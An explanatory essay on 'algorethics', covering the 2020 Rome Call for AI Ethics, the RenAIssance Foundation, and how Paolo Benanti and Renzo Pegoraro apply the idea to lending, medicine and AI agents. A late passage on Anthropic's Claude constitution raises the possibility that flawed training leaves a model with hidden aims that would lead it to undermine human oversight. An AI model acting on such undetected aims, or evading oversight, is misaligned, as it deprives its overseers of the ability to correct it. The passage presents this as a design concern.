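# Algorethics, Renzo Pegoraro and the RenAIssance Foundation

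## The Rome Call, the RenAIssance Foundation and the origin of the word "algorethics"

Algorethics is an ethics of algorithms meant to guide an artificial intelligence (AI) system from the start of its design. The word combines "algorithm" and "ethics". Italians write *algoretica*, and Vatican translators often hyphenate the English word as "algor-ethics". The term is used mostly in Catholic discussion of technology, and it spread mainly through the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary statement of principles that a Vatican academy, two technology companies, a UN agency and the Italian government signed on 28 February 2020.

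Paolo Benanti is a Franciscan friar and moral theologian who was teaching the ethics of technology at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome when the Call appeared. He is scientific director of the RenAIssance Foundation, the Vatican non-profit that promotes the Call. Renzo Pegoraro earned a medical degree at Padua in 1985, then entered the seminary and made his career in bioethics. He was chancellor of the Pontifical Academy for Life from 2011 until Pope Leo XIV made him its president, and he took up the new post at the end of May 2025, according to Catholic News Service's *CNS interviews the new president of the Pontifical Academy for Life*.

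The Academy advises the Vatican on bioethics. It can study, publish and convene, but it cannot regulate. John Paul II founded it on 11 February 1994, and Leo XIV signed new statutes for it on 27 February 2026. Under these statutes, the Catholic magazine Omnes reports, its mission is to defend and promote the value of human life, which does not obviously include AI. *Una ricerca etica condivisa nell'era digitale*, an article in the Jesuit journal La Civiltà Cattolica, traces the Academy's move into AI to a letter in which Pope Francis asked it to study the new technologies more systematically. The Academy devoted one annual assembly to "robo-ethics" and the next, in 2020, to AI.

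### The signing of 28 February 2020

The 2020 assembly lasted three days. The first two were a conference on ethics, law and health called "The 'Good' Algorithm?". On the third morning the Academy presented the Call at a public event, "RenAIssance. For a Humanistic Artificial Intelligence". *Rome call for AI Ethics* (Pegoraro and Curzel, 2023) lists the signatories: Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then the Academy's president; Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; John Kelly III, a senior executive of IBM; Qu Dongyu, director-general of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO); and Paola Pisano, minister for technological innovation, on behalf of the Italian government. David Sassoli, then president of the European Parliament, attended and endorsed the text. Pegoraro and Curzel are both insiders, Pegoraro as the Academy's chancellor at the time and Elisabetta Curzel as the Foundation's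 press officer, so their article is good evidence for names and dates but weaker evidence for the importance of the occasion.

In an interview with the newspaper *La Stampa* four days before the signing, Benanti said the Academy wrote the text in response to promptings from Microsoft and IBM. The Brazilian institute IHU (2020) republished the interview in Portuguese. Both companies were among the five first signatories, so they had helped to bring about the pledge they signed. IBM also presents the Call's six principles as already present in its own Principles for Trust and Transparency. If that is right, signing added little to what the company already professed.

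### What the Call contains

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) is a few pages long. It has an introduction, three sections headed ethics, education and rights, and then a list of principles.

The ethics section of the Rome Call opens with the first article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and applies the second article's list of forbidden grounds for discrimination to algorithms. The Rome Call sets three requirements for technical progress: it must include every human being, have the good of humankind and of each person at its heart, and care for the planet. The Rome Call also requires that people know when they are dealing with a machine.

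On education, the signatories call for school and university curricula that span the humanities, science and technology. They also want lifelong learning for the elderly, who should keep access to offline services as other services go digital, and they want AI used to help people with disabilities.

The rights section is the closest the Rome Call comes to policy. It proposes a "duty of explanation", under which a person could learn the logic behind an algorithm's decision and the algorithm's purpose. It also favours new regulation for technologies that put human rights at higher risk, naming facial recognition. The Call describes legal rules as indispensable "in some cases", so it does not ask governments to leave regulation entirely to companies.

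Near the end of this section, the signatories declare that they can reach their goals only if an "algor-ethical" vision guides the work on every algorithm "from the very beginning". They call this "an approach of ethics by design", which means settling ethical requirements while planning and building a system. Two sentences later, the drafters define "algor-ethics" as "the ethical use of AI", which sounds like a matter for people using the finished product. The two can be reconciled, since a well-designed system is easier to use well, but the drafters do not try to do so, and they give engineers no procedure for ethical design or ethical use.

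They do give six principles. The wording has changed since 2020, as a comparison with the RenAIssance Foundation's page *The call* shows.

| Principle | Meaning in the 2020 text | Meaning in the Foundation's later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | AI systems must "in principle" be explainable | Everyone must be able to understand AI systems |
| Inclusion | The needs of all people count, so that everyone can benefit and develop | Systems must discriminate against no one, because all have equal dignity |
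| Responsibility, later accountability | Those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly | Someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does |
| Impartiality | Do not create bias or act on it | Systems must not follow or create biases |
| Reliability | Systems must work reliably | AI must be reliable |
| Security and privacy | Systems must work securely and respect users' privacy | The same |

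The phrase "in principle" allowed a broad exception for systems that learn from data, since their own builders often cannot say why they produced a given output. The later wording drops the phrase and requires systems to be understandable by everyone, not just explainable, a standard few existing systems would meet. The third principle changed more, from describing how designers should behave in 2020 to requiring that a person answer for the result. Pegoraro gave another reading in a January 2023 lecture, where he explained responsibility mainly as good dialogue with, and good education for, the people who design and deploy AI. A company could satisfy his reading with a training course, but to satisfy the Foundation's it would have to decide who answers when something goes wrong.

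Neither version of the Call, however, defines reliability. The Call doesn't specify what a system must do reliably, how often, or by whose measurement, which are the first things an engineer would ask.

The wording of the promise has also become stronger. In the 2020 text, the sponsors "express their desire to work together" to promote algorethics. On the Foundation's page, signatories "commit to follow and comply with" the principles, and also to request AI whose sole goal is not greater profit or the gradual replacement of people at work. The 2020 text has a line about technology supporting human beings instead of gradually replacing them, but it never mentions profit. Neither version includes an audit, a reporting duty, a deadline or a penalty, so evidence of whether signing has changed any company's conduct has to come from elsewhere.

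### Where the word comes from

By 2016, communication scholars were writing in English about "algorithmic ethics", meaning judgments about whether a particular published algorithm is itself improper, unethical or illegal, and philosophers had already mapped the ethical problems that algorithms raise. The contraction "algorethics" seems to have come later. Benanti's book *Oracoli. Tra algoretica e algocrazia* ("Oracles: between algorethics and algocracy") was published in Rome in 2018. "Algocracy" is his term for rule by algorithms that people can neither see nor contest, and he proposes algorethics as the alternative. The book is the earliest use of the word that Pegoraro and Curzel cite. This makes Benanti the most likely source of the word in the Vatican, though someone else may have coined it earlier.

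Francis took up the word the following year, in an address on 14 November 2019 to a congress on protecting children online. In *Udienza ai partecipanti al Convegno "Promoting Digital Child Dignity"*, Francis (2019) praised Safety by Design, an Australian government initiative that asks firms to build in protection while they are still developing a product. He then discussed software that finds and removes illegal images, and appealed to computer engineers to feel personally responsible for the future they were building. He said it was up to them to promote a new field of ethics, *algor-etica*. He had therefore linked the word to the design stage three months before the Rome Call, in a speech about child abuse.

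The following February, Paglia read out an address for Francis at the Academy's assembly. In that address, *Meeting with the Participants in the Plenary Assembly*, Francis (2020) described algorethics as a discipline just beginning to emerge, whose aim was "a competent and shared review" of the processes by which people bring technology into their relationships. In November he had left the matter to the engineers, with the Church's support, but he now warned that trusting in the moral sense of researchers and developers was not enough, and he wanted "intermediate social bodies" to speak for users and educators.

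Benanti used the word in a more technical sense. In the *La Stampa* interview he called for a new chapter of ethics that would put values such as fairness and solidarity into machines, in a form the machines could use. The word has therefore had two different meanings from the beginning, a shared review by society and a set of instructions for a computer.

Sources also differ on who coined "algorethics". In *The Ethics of AI in the Care for Life*, a lecture at Anáhuac University in Mexico on 25 January 2023, Pegoraro (2023) said that the expression "comes from Pope Francis" and dated it to the meeting of 28 February 2020. That cannot be right, because Francis's 2020 address refers back to his speech of November 2019, and Benanti's book is older than both. Pegoraro could have known this, since his article with Curzel, which *Medicina y Ética* accepted on the day of the lecture, cites Benanti's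 *Oracoli* in its note on "algor-ethics". Perhaps he meant only that Francis had given the word its standing. Francis cited his own earlier speech and not Benanti, so anyone who reads only the papal texts will think that Francis coined the word.

De Persis (2023), writing for the Foundation, reports that Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, called at the UN General Assembly in September 2023 for "the practical application of the concept of 'algorethics'", which she explained as ethics for algorithms. Benanti has continued to use the word. In the subtitle of *The Time is Out of Joint*, a lecture for the opening of the academic year at the university of Reggio Calabria, he proposed an algorethics "to tame computational power" (Benanti, 2025).

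### The four principles of Catholic social teaching

Francis named four principles of Catholic social teaching and wanted algorethics to serve as "a bridge" by which they could enter digital technology.

- **Dignity** is the worth that every person has simply as a person, whatever their abilities, wealth or usefulness to others.
- **Justice** means giving each person and group what is due to them, including a fair share of goods and burdens.
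- **Subsidiarity** is the rule that larger bodies should leave to smaller ones, such as families, towns and associations, whatever these can do for themselves, and should help them where they cannot.
- **Solidarity** is the duty to treat the good of others, the weakest above all, as one's own concern.

Very little of this vocabulary is in the Call. Dignity appears several times and solidarity once, in the passage on access to education, but the Call does not mention justice, subsidiarity, God or the Church. It bases its argument on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights instead, which no doubt made it easier for Microsoft, or a government, to sign. Among its six principles, impartiality corresponds fairly clearly to dignity and justice, and inclusion to solidarity.

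Subsidiarity is harder to match to the Call's six principles. Applied to AI, it would presumably concern who decides, for instance whether a hospital or its software supplier sets the rules by which a system ranks patients, and none of the six addresses that. Francis's "intermediate social bodies" come closest to subsidiarity, but the Call did not create any.

### The Foundation

Francis established the RenAIssance Foundation at Paglia's request on 12 April 2021, thirteen months after the signing, to spread the Rome Call. The foundation is named the same as the event where the Call was first signed. The news came out only on 18 May, when *Vatican sets up AI foundation* (2021), from the Italian news agency ANSA, reported it, citing unnamed sources, and added that the statute had already been approved.

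The RenAIssance Foundation says it has "public canonical juridical personality", which in Church law means that it is a body set up by Church authority to act in the Church's name, rather than a private association of believers. It has its seat at the Academy, inside Vatican City, and appears in the city state's register of non-profit organisations. It is also an "instrumental entity" of the Academy, meaning that it exists to carry out the Academy's work and acts on its behalf. Like the Academy, it is not a regulator, and it is not an independent watchdog.

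The RenAIssance Foundation exists to support the Academy's reflection on how new technologies affect human life. Its stated aims are to promote this reflection among prominent people in science, the Church, culture, business and the professions, to encourage research and work with states, international bodies, universities and companies to spread the Rome Call, and to raise money for these activities. They do not include checking what signatories do. The Foundation's page gives its bank details beside an invitation to sign.

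Under Paglia, who presided over both the RenAIssance Foundation and the Academy, Benanti was scientific director, Father Andrea Ciucci coordinated the secretariat, Davide De Persis managed projects and Curzel handled communication. Benanti still holds his post, and Ciucci is now secretary general of both the Foundation and the Academy. In its 2026 news items, the Foundation calls Pegoraro, now an archbishop, president of the Academy and gives him no separate title for the Foundation.

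## Paolo Benanti's case for building ethics into algorithms

Benanti began in mechanical engineering before he became a friar. He set out his argument for algorethics at length in 2023, in an address to a meeting on the Rome Call that Jewish, Muslim and Catholic bodies jointly sponsored. The argument starts with chipped stone. Well over half of the address is about tools, language and the printing press, and he turns to AI late.

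### From stone tools to the control of people

Benanti argues that human beings have always dealt with their surroundings through tools, which he calls the "techno-human condition". The German philosopher Arnold Gehlen attributed this to weakness, since people lack the specialised organs of other animals and compensate with technique. Benanti instead attributes it to a "surplus", meaning that human life exceeds what biology provides for and people express the excess through technology. His example is a student who takes notes because memory can't hold the whole lecture. The example fits Gehlen's reading just as well, but Benanti's argument only needs the point both readings share, that there is no human life without tools to return to. This is why he calls technology a gift and never proposes doing without AI.

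Benanti then classes language as a technology that people invented and keep rebuilding as they use it. A speaker can direct a listener's imagination towards things neither of them can see, such as a grandparent, a plan or a duty. He borrows a joke from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, that however eloquently a dog barks, it cannot tell you that its parents were honest but poor. Law, morality and lying all depend on this ability.

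In a lecture for the University of Notre Dame, released as a podcast by the university's online platform ThinkND (*Soc(AI)ety Seminars, Part 4*), Benanti discussed what many linguists would say about language, that it is a biological capacity nobody invented. He accepted Noam Chomsky's view that the human brain is made for syntax, and compared syntax to the handle of a hammer, which explains how a hand can hold the tool but not what the tool is for.

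Benanti treats language as a technology, so he expects changes in it to change its users, and he offers printing as proof. Medieval maps put Jerusalem at the centre, while later ones laid a uniform grid over land and sea. Hours varied in length with the seasons until mechanical clocks made them equal. Following the historian Alfred Crosby, he holds that this was how Europeans learned to think in quantities, and that computing is an equally large change. In the last century, computers gave people enough power over matter to reach the Moon and build the atomic bomb. He concludes that now that machines handle language, "we can control people and their destinies".

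The argument depends most on that last step, which the 2023 address supports least. In the ThinkND lecture, Benanti tried to support it with cybernetics, the study of control through feedback, in which a sensor's signal changes what a machine does next. For example, a lift door reopens when a passenger breaks a beam of light. Benanti said that when a person is part of such a loop, it becomes hard to tell which side is in control, since a teenager directs a phone by touch but its notifications prompt the teenager to touch it again. He added the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, effortful thinking, and warned that fluent machines could keep people in the fast kind. He also told the well-known story of Amsterdam's airport, where a painted insect in the urinals cut cleaning costs after signs had failed.

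Benanti concludes more from these examples than they support. A painted insect can change a man's aim, but that doesn't show that design can change his destiny. Benanti called speaking AI "the perfect system to change and control our behavior", but he described no experiment in which a speaking AI had done so. The weaker claim that designers steer people, often without their noticing, is much easier to defend and is probably enough for his argument.

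He has better cases for the weaker claim. In the same lecture he retold the political theorist Langdon Winner's account of Robert Moses, the official who built much of modern New York. Moses's bridges over the parkway to Jones Beach were too low for buses, so only people with cars could get there, which at the time meant mostly the white middle class. Benanti acknowledged that critics doubt whether Moses intended this. Intent is not in doubt in the example he gave in his November 2025 lecture at Reggio Calabria. In July 2009, Benanti recalled, Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindles because the seller had not held the rights. The customers owned the device but only had a licence for the software and the books. This case differs from the bridges because a company that controls an object's software can change the object after selling it.

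### The car and its destination

Benanti's main conclusion in 2023 was that an "engineers' ethic" of checking whether a product meets its standards is not enough, since careful design does not make a weapon less dangerous. He then compared AI to a car. A manufacturer can guarantee that the brakes will stop the car within a certain distance, which corresponds to reliability, and can publish drawings of the brakes for anyone to inspect, which corresponds to transparency. Neither helps the driver decide where to go. He calls questions about the destination "sapiential", meaning that they require wisdom more than technical knowledge, and he thinks religious traditions can contribute to them.

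The comparison raises a problem for the Rome Call, since transparency and reliability are two of its six principles. By Benanti's reasoning, a system could satisfy both and still serve a bad purpose. Inclusion, another of the principles, comes closer to stating a purpose, but it is very broad.

He also changes the metaphor when he introduces algorethics. After saying that the real question is the destination, he says that people need "ethical guardrails" to keep the car from flying off the road, and that they need algorethics. But guardrails only keep a car on the road its driver has taken, wherever it leads. Perhaps he means algorethics to cover both the limits on a machine and the public argument about what the machine is for. Programmers can work on the limits, but people have to argue about the purpose among themselves, and they may decide not to build the machine.

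### What Benanti asks of the machine

Benanti was most specific in *Artificial intelligence. Paolo Benanti*, an interview with the Italian Catholic news agency SIR soon after Italy's ministry for economic development appointed him to a group of experts on AI. He says that algorethics would contain "tables of values, principles and norms translated into the language of machines". He also wants outside bodies to certify the machines, and lawyers, ethicists and engineers to work on the rules together. He asks whether algorithms should remain "black boxes" under copyright or become transparent "crystal" ones, but leaves the question open.

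Benanti's most original proposal in the interview is that designers should "insinuate" a kind of uncertainty into the machine, so that when it is in doubt it asks a human being to validate its decision. In the ThinkND lecture he kept the general idea that a human being must stay "in the loop", and said that people must write the new chapter of ethics and machines execute it, but he gave no rule for an uncertain machine. The 2025 lecture has neither a list of criteria nor a discussion of machines deferring to people. By then Benanti was mostly concerned with who owns the computing power, and he called for education in how algorithms work and which values their designers have put into them.

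AI researchers have had a similar idea. The magazine Skeptic describes how Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, came to think that a machine's uncertainty about human objectives is permanent, and how the roboticist Anca Dragan has been turning that view into working algorithms. Russell's machine always has a reason to attend to people because it is never sure what they want, but Benanti's already has a table of values and asks only when it is unsure about a case. Benanti doesn't say how much doubt is enough, or whether he means doubt about the facts or about what is right.

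### A worked example: the lender

Benanti used lending to illustrate why a machine needs ethical values in a podcast summarised in the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab's *Father Paolo Benanti Explores Rome Call for AI Ethics*. He did not work through the example. The lender and all the numbers below are invented to show what his demand would involve for a designer.

A thousand people apply for loans of equal size, 500 from each of two groups. In the first group 400 would repay, and in the second 300. If the bank could predict repayment perfectly, it could lend to exactly those who would repay, approving 80% of the first group and 60% of the second. Or it could approve the same share of each group, starting with the applicants it predicts will repay.

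| Rule | Loans to first group | Loans to second group | Refused, though they would repay | Approved, though they would not repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to everyone who would repay | 400 (80%) | 300 (60%) | None | None |
| Approve 60% of each group | 300 | 300 | 100, all in the first group | None |
| Approve 70% of each group | 350 | 350 | 50, all in the first group | 50, all in the second group |
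| Approve 80% of each group | 400 | 400 | None | 100, all in the second group |

The bank makes 700 loans under both the first rule and the 70% rule. A defender of the first rule will point out that it judges all applicants by the same test, whether they will repay. The 70% rule turns away 50 people who would have repaid, because of their group, and harms 50 others by giving them loans on which they will default. A defender of equal approval will ask why the second group repays less often. If the cause is low wages, or banks that refused their parents credit, then lending based on perfectly accurate predictions extends the old injustice to the next generation.

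Under the Rome Call's principle of impartiality, designers should not create bias or act on it. One side can argue that the 70% rule creates bias and the other that the first rule acts on it, and the principle's wording doesn't settle the dispute. Anti-discrimination law may rule out some options, but someone still has to choose among the rest. A bank that chooses equal approval rates must also set the rate, since 60%, 70% and 80% disadvantage different people.

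Benanti's rule about doubt doesn't help here. A perfect predictor is never in doubt about repayment, so no case would ever be referred to a person, although the moral question is present from the start. The rule would have some effect with a real predictor. The designers could send every applicant whose estimated chance of repaying is between, say, 45% and 55% to a loan officer. They would have to choose that range, give the officer information that the machine lacks, and allow enough time for a proper review. If the range is narrow, the officer will see almost no applicants. The officer would also be applying the bank's rule about the two groups, whichever it was, with no special authority to change it.

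### Where these choices lie in a trained model

People make the ethical choices behind a large language model when they select its training data, set the goals that training rewards, write guidelines for its conduct, and decide which tests it must pass before release. They do not write its values into the code line by line. The AI company Anthropic publishes its guidelines for its Claude models, and these are the closest thing in current practice to the text Benanti wants people to write and machines to execute. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that the document plays "a crucial role" in training. Anthropic uses it to produce artificial training examples and to rank the model's answers, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). *Claude's Constitution* also warns that Claude may not always behave as intended. The guidelines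 are therefore good evidence of Anthropic's intentions, but testing is needed to find out how the model actually behaves.

The comparison shows one weakness in Benanti's proposal, which is that tables of norms suggest rules. Askell and colleagues generally prefer to cultivate judgement, with a short list of absolute prohibitions as a backstop. They worry that a model learns more from a rule than the rule's content. If trainers teach it always to recommend professional help, even when that does the person no good, it may learn that it is the kind of entity that protects itself first. They concede that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, which would help an outside certifier of the sort Benanti has in mind.

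The other weakness also concerns doubt. Anthropic, like Benanti, would usually rather have the model seek clarification or raise a concern than act on its own. But it also wants Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning", because flawed training could leave a model with bad values that it cannot detect in itself. Such a model would have no doubt, so under Benanti's rule it would never ask. A designer who followed his interview to the letter would leave out Anthropic's safeguard, though one can add it without giving up his idea. The interview was short, and he gave it well before companies had models like these to train.

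### Whose ethics?

In *Magnifica humanitas* (May 2026), his first encyclical, or formal teaching letter, Leo XIV considers the possibility that engineers could solve all of these problems and give a machine whatever morality they liked. He writes that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people determine what that morality is.

By "not enough", Leo allows that a more moral AI would be worth having. His complaint is about who decides, so the sentence doesn't reject the whole project, though it is easy to misread that way. Elsewhere in the letter, he likewise criticises companies and states for racing towards bigger algorithms and datasets for the sake of dominance. Even Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong*, a mostly disappointed review, credits him with seeing the problem of a few private companies making decisions about AI on everyone's behalf.

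Anthropic's constitution is an obvious case. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be ethical in a way that people from many traditions would recognise, and they aim for value judgements that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders" can feel reasonably comfortable with. To their credit, they admit that this is "not fully neutral", but a company still wrote the text and can revise it. The Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah is one of its listed authors. Shafiabady, von Guttner Sporzynski and Cornish report in *Pope Leo warns of AI’s risks to humanity in his first encyclical* that he stood beside the pope at the encyclical's presentation and acknowledged there that companies like his need moral guidance. Guidance from the Vatican would involve slightly more people, but it would not by itself meet Leo's objection, which applies to a few theologians as much as to a few engineers.

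In his 2023 address, Benanti said that religious traditions do not bring ready-made answers, and that their contribution is to help humankind "decide for itself". He called the Rome Call a "public space" in which questions about the purposes of technology can be heard. His 2025 lecture, six months before the encyclical, came close to Leo's diagnosis. He argued that a handful of companies control the computing power and so determine who can build AI, what kind they build and who profits. To counter this, he proposed promoting a culture, with universities at its centre, that would make algorethics widespread and effective.

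This is a fairly convincing reply to the suspicion that the Vatican wants to program Catholic doctrine into machines, but a much weaker reply to Leo. A public space lets people raise a question but does not in itself give them a say in the answer, and the Call has no procedure by which humankind, or even a bank's customers, could decide anything. Better education would help people argue with the companies, but the companies would still make the choice.

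Leo asks for something more concrete on credit. OSV News quotes him as writing that decisions based on data and algorithms must be "understandable, contestable and subject to oversight". In the invented bank, these requirements would protect an applicant whom the machine had misjudged, but they would do less for one of the 50 people in the first group whom the 70% rule turns away. She could understand the decision, contest it and prove that she would repay, and the bank could agree with her and still refuse, because the predictor made no mistake and the rule worked as intended. To change the rule, she would need a say in choosing it or the people who set it, and Benanti does not explain in any of these talks how she would get one.

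## Renzo Pegoraro's use of the idea in medicine and at the Academy

Pegoraro came to algorethics from hospital ethics. After his medical degree he studied moral theology, became a priest in 1989 and took an advanced degree in bioethics. He taught nursing ethics at Bambino Gesù, the Vatican's children's hospital in Rome, and presided over the European Association of Centres for Medical Ethics from 2010 to 2013, Catholic News Service reports. Benedict XVI made him the Academy's chancellor, and as its president he now also heads the Foundation, according to *Salesforce firma la Rome Call for AI Ethics* (Pontifical Academy for Life, 2025).

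He set out his version of algorethics in 2023, in the January lecture at Anáhuac University and in the article with Curzel published that spring. In both he describes it as a source of direction and guidance, not "an instrument of restraint". He wants it to start with the design of each algorithm, as in the Call. But he talks mostly about people, while Benanti wanted tables of values that a machine could execute. Pegoraro wants politicians, universities, charities and churches to seek a consensus on what makes a system trustworthy, and doctors, nurses and students to learn what AI is for. He has no design method of his own, and at the end of the lecture he referred his audience to a 2021 recommendation that G20 governments adopt one.

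Pegoraro objects to restraint on theological grounds. He says human beings have a calling to cultivate and develop creation, so Christian ethics should be confident about science and welcome innovation. He worries more that ethics will develop too slowly to keep up.

In the lecture he also asks for special attention to "nascent life", alongside the disabled and the elderly. In Catholic usage that means the embryo and the fetus. The Call's six principles don't mention either, and Microsoft and IBM presumably did not think they were committing to this when they signed. He doesn't explain what it would require of a designer, even in an obvious case such as software that ranks embryos for fertility clinics.

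### Health data, care of the elderly and early diagnosis

Pegoraro tests the idea on three uses of AI. On health data, Pegoraro and Curzel are mainly concerned with consent. Patients have a right to know and understand what happens to their data, yet most people can't manage the cookies on a website. European law lets people demand that an organisation erase their data, but Pegoraro and Curzel doubt this is easy to apply to AI. A hospital can delete a patient's record, for instance, but a model trained on it may retain some of the information. As a warning, they cite DeepMind Health, which has the same owner as Google. The company acquired sensitive data on 1.6 million patients, including HIV diagnoses and overdoses, without telling them beforehand.

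Pegoraro and Curzel begin their discussion of elderly care with a real shortage of carers. Populations in richer countries are ageing, fewer relatives can provide unpaid care, and paid carers cost more and more. Pegoraro and Curzel describe products that might help: a phone app that monitors whether people take their pills, a talking device that keeps them company and reminds them to take their medicine, and a system of six AI cameras with sound recorders that lets relatives watch a person at home. The camera system uses facial recognition, which the Call singles out as a risk to human rights. Pegoraro and Curzel note that the old person must be willing, but they don't discuss what should happen when that person has dementia, which is when a family would most want the cameras.

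Their discussion of early diagnosis leads to their main fear. They say the fundamental problem with AI is "its amazing efficiency", because it breaks both the patient and the doctor-patient relationship into "mini-problems". For example, an 80-year-old widow might have a fall sensor, a pill-checking app and a program that reads her scans. All three could work perfectly, and still nobody might notice that she has hardly eaten since her husband died.

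This fear is plausible, but Pegoraro and Curzel cite no study showing that AI makes the problem worse, and specialists were dividing patients up long before AI. Algorethics, as Pegoraro presents it, also does little about the problem. The widow's fall sensor could satisfy all six principles of the Call, and she would still need a doctor or nurse whose job is to put the results together and who has enough time to talk to her. Engineers can't provide that by designing a better sensor.

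### The breast-screening claim

Pegoraro and Curzel present breast cancer as the emblematic success of early detection. They write that AI "almost completely eliminates false positives", with 99% accuracy, and so removes the cost of unnecessary biopsies. A false positive is a healthy woman whom the test flags as possibly having cancer. Their sources are a web page by the professional services firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and an article in the magazine *Wired*, whose headline is about software that assesses people's risk of cancer before symptoms appear. Neither is a clinical trial, and predicting who is at risk is a different task from avoiding false positives.

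Even if the 99% figure were correct, the claim about false positives would not follow. Suppose 10,000 women are screened, 60 of them have cancer, and the software is right about 99% of the women with cancer and 99% of those without. It would find about 59 of the 60 cancers but also flag about 99 of the 9,940 healthy women, so most of the women it flagged would be healthy. A program that told every woman she was healthy would be right 99.4% of the time without finding any cancers.

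*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet*, provides much better evidence, from a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. False alarms were no more common with AI, but AI did not come close to eliminating them. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

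Pegoraro and Curzel were right that AI can help with early detection, but wrong about how it does so. In the trial, AI helped find cancers that radiologists would otherwise have missed. They could not have cited these results in 2023, but a physician writing in a journal of medical ethics could have been more cautious about relying on a consultancy's web page.

The trial also bears on Pegoraro's wish that AI support doctors rather than replace them, because the AI did some of both. In January 2026, the news service ecancer reported that interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload. Hospitals, rather than the software's designers, would decide whether to use the time saved to let radiologists talk to worried patients or to employ fewer radiologists.

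### What Pegoraro thinks a machine cannot do

Pegoraro's account of machines comes from *Contributions from the Catholic Church to ethical reflections in the digital era*, a short 2020 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that he wrote with the researcher Edoardo Sinibaldi and others. He went through its argument in the Anáhuac lecture. He said that human beings can question the criteria they use to make decisions, a capacity he calls moral conscience, while a machine can only calculate and offer solutions.

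Pegoraro would also like people to choose their words more carefully when describing machines. In his view, a machine has records but no memory, registers things without seeing or hearing them, and describes correlations without explaining them. He thinks its apparent decisions are logical calculations, and that only human beings have autonomy in the ethical sense.

This seems to contradict the article, in which Pegoraro and Curzel write that AI is unique in "its ability to act on its own", and that it adapts to its situation and works autonomously. The two claims are compatible if "autonomy" can mean either working unsupervised, as a robot vacuum cleaner does, or having a conscience, which nobody thinks a vacuum cleaner has.

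It is harder to see how anyone could build ethics into something incapable of ethics. On the most consistent reading of Pegoraro, the designers make the ethical judgments and the machine only applies constraints. In breast screening, for example, somebody has to decide how suspicious a scan must look before the clinic calls the woman back. A lower threshold catches more cancers but frightens more healthy women. Doctors and designers can weigh these effects, see how the screening programme works out and change their minds, while the software just applies the threshold they give it.

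On Pegoraro's account, the doubt that should make Benanti's machine consult a human being can only be doubt about the facts. The software can estimate how likely it is that a shadow is a tumour, but it can't assess whether the threshold is fair.

A sceptic will reply that today's language models can write a decent criticism of a screening threshold when asked. Pegoraro would presumably answer that this is calculation too. He may be right, and nothing a model wrote could prove him wrong. But then his distinction describes what goes on inside a machine and doesn't predict what the machine will do. In particular, a machine that cannot question its criteria may not follow the ones its designers had in mind, because training can leave a model with different aims, as Anthropic acknowledges of Claude.

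### Agents that work for hours without review

Constraints are easiest to rely on when a person checks each result, as a radiologist can. AI agents are harder to supervise because they carry out long series of actions using other software, sometimes for hours, before anyone checks their work.

Suppose a hospital's scanner breaks down and an AI agent has to rebook 300 appointments overnight. Its designers have told it to put urgent cases first and to let nobody wait more than four weeks. It must give the last early slot to either a woman whose appointment the hospital has already postponed twice or a man whose doctor has marked him urgent, as he does with every patient. If the agent follows its instructions literally, it will choose the man. A good receptionist would know about the doctor's habit and might well choose the woman.

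On Pegoraro's account, the agent has only calculated, not decided, and the responsibility lies with the designers and the hospital. That seems right, but it leaves open how they can exercise that responsibility while they are asleep. They could make the agent stop and ask, but this would use up much of the time it was supposed to save. They could forbid it to postpone anyone a third time, if they think of that in advance. Or they could have someone review its bookings in the morning, while there is still time to change them.

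Pegoraro and Curzel mention one relevant safeguard, a right to challenge an automated decision before a human expert, which they take from a paper given at the Academy's 2020 assembly. It would help a patient who knows there was a decision to challenge, but the woman in the example gets a text message with a new date and has no reason to think that any decision was made against her.

### From the Salesforce signing to the Lateran Palace

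When Pegoraro took over the Academy in 2025, he said that AI must keep "a human-centered approach" and that the Rome Call initiative opposed military uses of AI, according to *Pope Leo XIV wants to prioritize AI* (Religion News Service). None of the Call's six principles mentions weapons, so he may have inferred this opposition from its general demand that AI serve human beings. That July, he told Catholic News Service that the biggest issue in AI was data: who manages it, how they use and store it, and what the big technology companies want it for. He called for a global "grand coalition" to protect data because he thought the work of the European Union and the United Nations was not enough.

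On 27 October 2025 the software company Salesforce signed the Call. In the Pontifical Academy for Life's statement, Pegoraro welcomed the signature as a way of translating ethics into the practice of AI development, and said a company like Salesforce could put ethics into the "DNA" of AI from the design stage. The image is odd because he had warned against describing machines in terms borrowed from human life, and it suggests that the machine itself would have the ethics. He also said that such companies were ideally placed to develop solutions guaranteeing that the Call's principles are applied. They have the engineers to do so, but he was relying on signatories to guarantee their own compliance.

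In the same statement, Sabastian Niles, Salesforce's president and chief legal officer, mentioned the company's AI agents and said that people and AI must work together responsibly. Pegoraro's remarks did not mention agents, although Salesforce describes its business as helping companies become "agentic".

Two weeks later the Academy and an international federation of Catholic doctors held a conference on AI and medicine. According to *Vatican gathers global experts on AI and medicine* (Digital Watch), speakers warned against reducing patient care to data, a worry much like Pegoraro's about mini-problems.

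Pegoraro spoke more broadly on 25 May 2026, at a conference in Rome's Lateran Palace that the Academy organised with the consultancy Deloitte. He said that discussing governance, capital and work means asking who is guiding these processes, by which criteria, and with what effects on the most vulnerable. This is closer than anything in the 2023 lecture to Leo's complaint that a few people determine the morality of machines. *Archbishop Pegoraro* (Rome Call for AI Ethics, 2026) also quotes him as saying that AI "cannot decide on its own what is right", and that this responsibility "remains ours".

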